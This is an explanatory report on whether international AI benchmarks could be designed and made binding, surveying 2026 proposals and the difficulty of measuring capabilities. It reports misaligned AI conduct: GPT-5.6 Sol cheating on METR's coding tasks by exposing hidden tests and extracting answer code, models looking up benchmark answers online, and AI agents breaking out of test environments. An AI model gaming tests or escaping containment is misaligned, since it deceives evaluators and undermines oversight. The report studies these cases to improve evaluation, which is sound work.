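# International benchmarks for AI safeguards and capabilities: who would design them and whether they could bind

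## What an international AI benchmark would be

An international AI benchmark would be a common test for the most capable AI systems, with the same tasks, procedure and scoring rule regardless of who runs it or in which country. It would let governments compare what these systems can do and how well their safeguards hold, without relying on developers' own claims. As of 4 December 2026, no group of governments has agreed on one. The UN's scientific panel on AI found in its preliminary report of July 2026 that countries have no shared standards for evaluating AI systems and that developers largely design the safety tests themselves, according to Kumari in *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*.

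That panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), has 40 experts who report once a year. They present their findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of all UN member states. The forum first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the UN (2026) announced that it will next meet in New York in May 2027. The national AI institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models. Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

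### The vocabulary

An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, a scoring rule and a procedure for running it, so that results for different systems, or from different testers, can be compared. A toxicologist who spends a week questioning a model to learn how much it knows about poisons has carried out an evaluation, but nobody else could repeat it exactly. If she instead writes down 300 questions with a marking key, and other people put the same questions to other models, she has made a benchmark.

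Evaluations also include experiments on people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts benchmarks, which assess a model's outputs against a fixed test set, with trials that give randomly chosen participants access to an AI system and measure how that access affects their performance. Terminology varies between documents. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide for outside testers that the Network issued in July, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise, but acknowledges in a footnote that others often call the set a benchmark and the exercise an evaluation.

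Benchmarks most often measure capabilities. A capability is something a system can do when a competent person prompts it and gives it suitable tools, whether or not its developers intended it. For example, a model trained to repair software may also be good at breaking into software. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition that includes planned, unplanned, emerging and dangerous capabilities.

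A safeguard is a measure that stops a capability from causing harm. Examples include refusal training, filters, monitoring, limits on who gets access, containment of the system and security against theft of the model. Testing a safeguard reveals little about the capability it restrains. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and will do so for anyone who gets round the refusal. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, add that capability and safety tests can rank models in opposite orders. GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge but may come out worse on safety, because GPT-2 was too weak to help design a weapon.

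A threshold is a level of measured capability, or of a proxy such as the computing power used in training, at which somebody is supposed to act. If a developer must call in outside testers once its model solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks, 60% is the threshold, and the model's score is the measurement compared with it. Policy documents often refer instead to risk thresholds, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as limits that divide acceptable from unacceptable risk and trigger specific actions. These are harder to set because risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and a benchmark score measures neither. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. They also show that such rates can differ greatly from how often unsafe answers occur in real use. Claude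 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hateful content. When the failure rates are weighted by how often each subject comes up in real conversations, unsafe answers about hate are roughly six times as frequent as those about self-harm.

The last term is the technical standard, a documented specification agreed by a recognised body, which is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A standard might specify how to build and report a test, while a benchmark is the test itself, including its tasks. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a project at IEEE, the engineers' association, to standardise how testers assess the fairness of machine-learning systems, including definitions, metrics and test cases. A benchmark can also become a standard informally, through habitual use. *The Benchmark Trap*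 (2026) describes how RealToxicityPrompts became the presumed measure of toxic language in this way, although its automatic scoring depends on an outside service that is due to close.

### One benchmark from start to finish

Suppose a government institute wants to know how well AI models find security flaws in ordinary software. The benchmark below is invented, but its steps follow the Network's guide.

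The institute first writes down that it is measuring the ability to find one unreported memory error in a program of up to 10,000 lines, with no human help. It also lists what the test leaves out, such as attacking a live network, so that nobody later reads the score as the likelihood of a real attack. Specialists then collect 800 programs, plant one flaw in each, and have human experts attempt a sample for comparison. They keep all of it secret because a model trained on the answers would score too high. Testers use 600 of the programs to tune prompts and settings and keep the other 200 for the final score, since tuning on the scored programs could inflate the result. This split falls within the Network's rule of thumb of 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

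The next component is the harness, the software that surrounds the model in a test and sets its tools, memory, time, money and number of attempts. Here the model gets a command line and a debugger, two hours per attempt, four attempts at each program and no internet connection, because models have sometimes looked up benchmark answers online. The same model might do much better with ten hours instead of two, so a score measures the model and harness together. How much else to hold constant depends on the test's purpose. The Network wants every model scored the same way, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do.

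The institute runs a small trial, fixes any problems, and then makes the full 800 runs (200 programs, four attempts each). It records the exact model version and whether the safeguards were on. They are off for this test, because a refusal would count as a failure even if the model could do the task. Staff check a sample of the logs for cheating, such as a model opening a solution file that someone left in the test folder.

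A script counts an attempt as a success if the model supplies an input that crashes the program at the planted flaw. The model solves 100 programs in all four attempts, 52 in none, and 48 in exactly two. That makes 496 successes in 800 attempts, or 62%.

The uncertainty in the 62% depends on what the institute wants to claim. If the claim covers only these 200 programs, the uncertainty comes from the 48 with mixed results, where another round of attempts might go differently. The standard error is then 1 percentage point, and the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 64%. If the claim covers programs of this kind in general, the institute must also allow for chance in which 200 were picked. The programs' individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.42. Dividing that by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of 3 points, which widens the interval to about 56–68%. More attempts per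 program would narrow the first interval but barely change the second, which can be narrowed substantially only by adding programs. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has applied a more refined statistical model to 22 frontier AI models on three common benchmarks, and reports that in many cases the statistical model quantifies the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

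### What "binding benchmark" runs together

So far, nobody has to do anything because of the 62%. Someone would have to make further decisions to create an obligation, and those decisions are more separate than the phrase "binding benchmark" suggests. A government that wanted to base a rule on the flaw-finding benchmark would have to fill in every row of this table.

| Layer | What it settles | In the invented case |
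|---|---|---|
| Measure | How to test | The 200 secret programs, the harness, the scoring rule, the error calculation |
| Threshold | Which score matters | 60% or more |
| Consequence | What must follow | No public release until a second laboratory has tested the safeguards |
| Duty | Who is legally obliged, and to whom | The developer, to the regulator of the country where it offers the model |

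Even the threshold row is incomplete, because the rule must also specify which number counts. A regulator would cite the 62%, while the developer would cite the 56% at the bottom of the interval.

Different bodies can be responsible for different layers, as they are for drinking water. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) lowered its guideline value for arsenic from 50 to 10 micrograms per litre. WHO guidelines are not binding, and the legal limit in the United States remained at 50 until the Environmental Protection Agency adopted the figure of 10 in 2001, giving suppliers until January 2006 to comply. In 1999, a US town whose water held 30 micrograms per litre was therefore at three times the WHO value but within the law. This difference did not depend on how arsenic was measured, which was a matter for laboratories and standards bodies. The duty to meet the legal limit came from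 an act of Congress that covers only public water systems, so federal law does not require anyone to act if a family's private well holds 30 micrograms per litre.

In AI policy, a duty to evaluate and a method for doing so do not always come together. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, which implies repeatable evaluation, but leaves the method open. NIST has set out draft practices for benchmark testing in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which it invited comments, but these are voluntary. A company can also set its own threshold and consequence by promising to hold back any model above a certain score. Bengio and colleagues call such conditional promises if-then commitments, a term that also covers regulations, so an if-then commitment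 may or may not be legally binding, even when the test is the same. Trade officials call checking a product against a document "conformity assessment", and the document may be a mandatory technical regulation or a voluntary standard, as the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, explains.

Public statements tend to blend the layers. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Global Dialogue in July that the world needs "common baselines for frontier systems" and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to the UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. The methods are a measure, while the baselines could be thresholds, minimum safeguards or agreed starting points for comparison. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also called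 for the safeguards that the risks demand, which are a consequence, when he spoke to the Security Council on 24 November. He wanted accountability to extend to companies too, but the remarks as reported do not specify a legal duty.

"Binding" here means only that a named party has a legal duty. A driver doing 70 in a 50 zone on an empty road is bound by the limit, even though they are breaking it and will probably go unpunished.

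### Three senses of "international"

A benchmark can be international because several states agree on it, because testers in several states run it, or because several states accept its results. Any of these can happen without the others, and people who call for international benchmarks seldom specify which they want.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that the Network's members have published a list of automated testing practices they agree on, along with the questions they have left open. This agreement between government institutes covers how to test, but it doesn't supply a common set of tasks or require any member to admit or refuse a model.

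A benchmark can spread internationally without any agreement between governments. Researchers download a public benchmark because it is free and others have reported scores on it, and within a year or two it can be in use on several continents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, has one indicator for whether a country takes part in joint international evaluations or shared protocols, and a separate one for whether foreign institutions have used the country's own benchmark.

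Acceptance is a legal or administrative act by which a regulator in one state relies on a test done in another instead of repeating it. When states promise this to each other, the arrangement is called mutual recognition. Acceptance is usually the most valuable of the three to a company that sells in many countries. It does not require a common test. For example, a visitor from Texas may drive in Britain for up to a year on a Texas licence, though Britain had no part in writing the Texas driving test. Two states could also agree on every word of the flaw-finding benchmark and still each insist on retesting models the other had tested, perhaps because neither trusts the other's staff with the secret programs.

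The first question in the title, who would design the benchmarks, covers which body would write the tasks, set the harness and scoring rule, guard the secret material and issue new versions. It also covers whether enough states would agree on that body's work, run the benchmarks or accept the results. The second question, whether the benchmarks could bind, is whether anyone with the power to create a legal duty would attach a threshold and a consequence to them, which state or company the duty would apply to, and to whom that state or company would have to answer.

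## What governments, companies and the United Nations have proposed

Between July and November 2026, ministers, company heads and UN officials asked for common ways to test frontier AI. They did so in speeches, a company post, a magazine article and two statements signed by heads of government. None of these is a draft treaty, and neither signed statement uses "shall", the word treaty drafters normally use to create an obligation. The verbs in the signed statements range from "explore", which a government can do by holding a meeting, to "commit", which makes a promise but doesn't by itself create a legal duty.

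Most of the proposals came in September, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into outside systems. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that month's UN General Assembly debate, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### Compatible rules, from Geneva

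CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries came to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The co-chairs' summary records what they heard and binds no delegation. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed. These are AI's promise for development; the gaps between countries in computing power and skills; the protection of human rights, especially children's; and the need for cooperation, since no government or company can govern AI alone. The list does not include a common test. The closest thing to one is a wish for "inclusive and interoperable approaches", where interoperable means that national rules can work together without being the same.

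Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, co-led the session on safety and proposed "minimal viable interoperability". She said that before the next Dialogue in May 2027, countries should make progress on shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting and methods for evaluating models in many languages. They should also build "pathways towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing, and certification". Her remarks come from the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an unofficial, automatically generated transcript.

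Her argument was largely about who designs the tests. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The United States held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%. She argued that countries and companies with that much capacity have more influence over which risks testers measure, which benchmarks others accept and which languages the tests cover. Models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text, so a model could pass a benchmark written only in English and still give dangerous answers in a Caribbean creole.

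Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends the plan as technical work that countries can do even while political tensions rise. Its list of the plan's elements leaves out mutual recognition, which would probably require the largest concession from governments, because a regulator that accepts a foreign test gives up its own test.

Even the easier elements may be difficult. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an IT services company that has to follow many countries' rules at once, told the Geneva session that his firm had struggled to build an AI model that would map one set of rules onto another. The standards body ISO and the European Union's AI Act both ask for transparency, he said, but ISO means that people can explain a model's outputs, while the Act requires logs and other evidence. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said Japan has been comparing the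 G7's Hiroshima framework for AI developers with that of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, and has found far more common ground than gaps. Ahmed's experience suggests some caution about that result, since the rules he studied agreed in broad intent but differed two or three levels down, in the individual requirements.

By September the minister was asking for more. *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), which Bogantes Zamora wrote with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, argues that developers should release new systems only after independent testing "against agreed thresholds of what they can do". The proposal ties release to thresholds but leaves open who would agree them and what would happen to a system that exceeded them. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora ask less of the UN itself, which they want to develop a "common reference baseline for safety" from existing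 documents, including the OECD's AI principles, the Hiroshima code of conduct and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Such a baseline would describe good practice, which countries could draw on when writing their own rules.

### Standards through the national institutes

OpenAI has suggested that an international body could build on the organisations that already test models. In May, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, floated an organisation that could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and might include China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that one way to create it would be to connect AI safety institutes around the world with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Early in July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an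 international forum. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that enforcement was the open question, because inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant but can see little of a model in training.

The fullest version followed on 21 September, in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. OpenAI's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. The company says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely. It wants common standards for measuring capabilities and progress towards self-improvement, for human oversight of automated research, and for reporting incidents. The incident standards would include shared severity levels and reporting thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards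 For Frontier AI*. Axios's report from the same day, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026), adds that OpenAI wants the incident standards to cover test settings as well as real use.

The institutes would do the technical work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) lists the countries whose institutes OpenAI has in mind: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also points to the Network as an existing structure. According to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026), CAISI would coordinate, and each country would decide whether and how to write the results into its law.

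According to InfoCom, OpenAI does not intend the standards as a system of licensing, compulsory checks before release or approval of models. NDTV Profit words this slightly differently, reporting that the standards would not "automatically" create any of these. That qualification makes sense, because if governments decide how to use the standards, one of them could base a licence on them. For the flaw-finding benchmark in the previous section, the institutes would agree on the 200 programs, the harness and the scoring rule. Washington, Tokyo and Nairobi would each decide whether 60% is too high and whether a developer must then call in a second laboratory, and they could reach different answers.

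OpenAI accepts legal duties at the national level. Twelve days earlier, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) had said that the company wanted to work with the US Congress on mandatory, capability-based safety regulation. So the company supports binding rules in the United States and shared methods internationally. The weak point is the choice of CAISI as coordinator, because it belongs to the government of the country that produced 59 of the 107 models in Bogantes Zamora's figures. Her worry about who chooses the benchmarks applies to it directly. OpenAI would presumably reply that CAISI and its partner institutes have expertise that most countries lack. That is true, but she was complaining about that same gap in expertise.

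Altman took the plan to the UN Security Council on 23 September, at a ministerial meeting convened by France. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share news of threats. He also argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This is a demanding condition if taken literally, but his reported remarks do not name anyone outside the company to judge the evidence.

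Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a broader proposal. Like Altman, he wanted common global standards for testing, in his case for misuse and loss of human control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do and check that others are keeping their commitments. These tasks are separate, since a test showing that a model could help someone design a pathogen cannot show whether a government has kept a promise not to use the model that way. Amodei's example of such a promise was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, one of the "narrow agreements" that he thought all countries could support.

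The other two speakers said less about measurement. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the Panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared mechanism for reporting them and international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design. Clément Delangue heads the AI platform Hugging Face, which AI agents had attacked in July. He suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, which record each step an AI agent took, but in the reported remarks he did not say who would impose the requirement. All four speakers were there as outside experts. At the same meeting, the United States warned that dialogue on AI must not drift towards global governance.

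### The two statements that leaders signed

Finland and Norway published their joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on the same day as OpenAI's post. As of 21 September, the official copy listed 22 signatories. They were Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, and 21 leaders or foreign ministers from 20 states, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The states were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, France, Japan and the United Kingdom were not on the list that day. The Call stayed open for other leaders to endorse, so the number may have grown.

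The signatories "call for" governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to evaluation they can trust. They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The leaders address the request for mandatory testing to companies, which can later remove a test from their own protocols. If they had wanted a legal requirement, they would more naturally have put the word "mandatory" in the request to governments, most of which they lead.

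The request to UN member states is the most ambitious but also the most weakly worded. They should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the only signed text that mentions capability thresholds, but it gives no level and does not make clear who would choose one. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting of states. If the threshold were 60% on the flaw-finding benchmark and a model scored 62%, the developer could still release the model while states discussed it. "Enable verification" is also vague, because the institution might do the checking itself or only arrange access for somebody else.

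Newspapers have sometimes described the Call as firmer than it is. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) says it calls for binding government oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the Call. Its signatories insist that AI "must" remain under human direction and control, but they don't oblige anyone in particular to keep it there.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which governments and companies signed together on 9 November, uses stronger verbs. The published text lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of these had already signed the Call. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, xAI and the governments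 of the United States and China are not listed.

The list has probably grown. On 23 November, French president Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had backed the Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). This is presumably the same text, but the report does not give the additional names. Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain access to markets.

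The signatories say that policy makers, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common technical standards and evaluation tools would support it, with a focus on loss of control and dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories "recognize" that the Network can help make methods and results comparable across regions. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which they say "could" hold benchmarking tools. This is the closest either signed text comes to a common benchmark. A shared repository of tools would not amount to one, since two laboratories could choose different tests from it and get results that can't be compared.

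The strictest-sounding passage is a commitment to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Those authorities would oversee compliance, and independent third parties would evaluate it. In a country with a strong regulator, this adds political weight to duties that developers already have, but it requires nothing where no authority has established or recognised a standard.

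Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that admits no outside evaluators today could arguably sign without changing its practice. They promise, without similar qualifications, to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down a model, even during training and internal use. However, the signatories do not tie this promise to a test result, so a company must be able to shut down a model, but the promise does not specify when it should.

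Other details suggest that the signatories did not mean to make law. The Dutch government files the Declaration as a "diplomatic statement". The text has no procedure for ratification or settling disputes, and it sets no deadline for creating the common framework. The signatories recognise only the value of "exploring whether" a mechanism for cooperating over incidents would help.

### A possible treaty, and a deadline

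Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that countries must "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", a legal form that the signed statements do not mention. In a framework convention, states agree on principles and institutions and leave much of the detail for later, as they did on climate change. A convention on AI could therefore enter into force years before states agreed on a benchmark or a threshold.

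Balakrishnan thought that countries may also need an institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the IAEA, which verifies compliance. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment and limits on what autonomous systems may do. He suggested that governments that disagree about regulation could begin by developing comparable testing methods and ways to report serious incidents quickly across borders.

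According to news headlines, Singapore proposed a convention, which is a little stronger than what he told the Assembly. He told reporters after the speech that it was too early to conclude whether one was necessary, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. Garekar notes that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the Turkish president, had also asked for a common international legal framework in his speech to the Assembly.

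On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown co-hosted by the UN and Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and set a one-year deadline. Reports differ on what he asked governments to do in that time. dpa-AFX quotes him asking them "to begin discussions". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP story, and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) both report that he asked for the framework itself within a year. He may well have said both. The difference matters for judging the outcome, because a government that sends a delegate to a first meeting in October 2027 will have met the first request but be about to miss the second.

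Guterres's framework would include common safety measures, coordinated approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of frontier models, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*. The outline covers both measurement and checking but names no body to do either. In his opening address, he said he was not assuming a one-size-fits-all model and spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). That is close to what Costa Rica proposed in July. He also proposed a fund to help countries test the safety of AI systems in their own conditions, which would partly address Bogantes Zamora's point about languages.

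Guterres's term ends in December 2026, before the deadline he set. He promised to advise his successor to treat the matter as a priority, but governments had not yet chosen a successor when he spoke, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. The next Global Dialogue falls about halfway through the year he gave governments.

The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is mainly about money. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reports. Asked about a hypothetical AI agent that hacked a Barbadian bank, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, supported holding the model's developer accountable and agreed that her government should be able to cut off access to models urgently. These measures would set out in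 national law who is responsible and what the consequence is, without waiting for a common test.

Guterres repeated his call before the Security Council on 24 November. He spoke of "working toward" the framework, and Xinhua's account of the speech mentions no deadline. He again urged states to start negotiating "a legally binding instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. In the reported text he did not ask for one on frontier AI, and the omission was probably deliberate, since he used the phrase for weapons.

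### The proposals against the four layers

The table breaks down each proposal by the layers a binding rule would need. A dash means the proposal has nothing definite on that layer.

| Proposal | Measure | Threshold | Consequence | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue co-chairs' summary, July | – | – | – | None: "observed" |
| Costa Rica, July | Shared terms, multilingual methods; no named author | – | – | None: "should advance" |
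| Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, 21 September | Independent testing; no named author | "Agreed thresholds", no level | No release before testing | None: "should" |
| OpenAI, 21 September | National institutes, coordinated by CAISI | For incident reports only | Left to governments | Left to governments |
| Finnish-Norwegian Call, 21 September | Governments, perhaps a new institution | Mentioned, no level | States meet | None: "call for", "explore" |
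| Altman and Amodei, 23 September | Common global standards; no named author | – | – | None yet; Amodei wants narrow agreements |
| Singapore, 26 September | Comparable methods, perhaps a new institution | – | Testing before deployment | Possible convention: "explore" |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Policy makers, researchers and developers | – | Ability to shut models down, no trigger | No new legal duty: "commit" |
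| Guterres, 23–24 November | Member states, through a framework | "Common baselines", undefined | Safeguards, unspecified | None yet: "begin discussions" |

A binding rule would need a threshold and a duty, but none of the texts sets a level of capability at which somebody must act or places a new legal duty on a named state or company. The entries in the measure column are mostly possible authors and general aims, and no proposal lists tasks, a test harness or a scoring rule. Several proposals include a consequence, but none specifies the score that would trigger it.

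## Measuring capabilities so that two testers get the same answer

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the tasks, test harness and scoring rule, so states would have to agree on all three before one country could rely on another's score.

Such a score needs validity, which means the test measures the danger it is named after. A model that scores 62% on the invented flaw-finding benchmark should also be good at finding flaws that nobody planted. The score also needs repeatability, so a laboratory in Tokyo that follows the same instructions should get about 62%. It also needs full elicitation, which means the testers got the model to do its best, for instance by giving it a good enough debugger.

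NIST says that consistent practices for AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". The Network's guide, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results or how to test AI agents, which are systems that use tools and work through long tasks. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but it refers testers to other documents for problems such as harness design. The three numerical cases below all come from agent tests.

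### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds AI benchmarks. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with humans.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores: 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that they still fit. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

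| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference in effort levels explains very little of the gap between the two headline scores. At maximum effort in both harnesses, Astra scored 62.7% in one and 98.6% in the other. The higher score also cost less, at about $17,300 compared with $26,100.

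News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large jump from Sol's 7.8%.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's launch. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI staff, describes how the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the two staff kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of dropping old moves, Sol's score on the public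 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a gain of a similar kind, so the effect is hard to dismiss.

ARC Prize now publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The Standard comparison is not fully neutral, since a model's score drops more if it was trained to rely on its earlier reasoning and the harness discards it. For a dangerous capability, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because an attacker would use the best settings available.

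A tester can also hold a score down on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text they read and write, per task in one set of cyber tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, though, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the measure it uses to track progress. AISI allows 100 million tokens in its larger network simulations, and scores were still rising when models reached that limit. Results like these are minimum estimates of a capability. A high score shows that a model can do the tasks, provided it didn't cheat, but a low score may only show that the testers stopped too soon.

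### Eleven hours, 71 hours or 270

METR, a research non-profit, measures models by their time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests its final answer had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate to over 270 hours, far beyond the longest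 tasks in the set. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all data on several of the most informative long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (the upper end is more than five years of full-time work). METR (2026) does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Suppose a treaty required outside testing of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule but would have to be tested under either of the others, even though its behaviour was the same in all three cases. Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model can do software work honestly, but the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do, although breaking into the marking system is a skill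 that a test of hacking ability should detect. Discarding the attempts probably isn't neutral, because it would remove hard tasks more often than easy ones.

Besides a shared rule, testers need to agree on what counts as cheating and how hard to search for it. METR thinks the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories could therefore use the same rule and still get different results.

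METR did conclude that Sol's skills in software and research were not far beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is reasonable expert judgement, but a second tester without those scores could not repeat it.

Ordinary answers can cause the same problem. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five widely used safety and bias benchmarks on 26 small language models. In the safety tests, automated judges gave 1 for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for an ambiguous one, such as gibberish. So many answers were ambiguous that the models' ranking changed significantly depending on how they were counted. For example, a model that gave 60% safe and 40% harmful answers would score 60%, and so would one that gave 30% safe, 60% ambiguous and 10% harmful answers. The second model's score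 would rise to 90% if ambiguous answers counted as safe and fall to 30% if they counted as harmful.

### Ten runs

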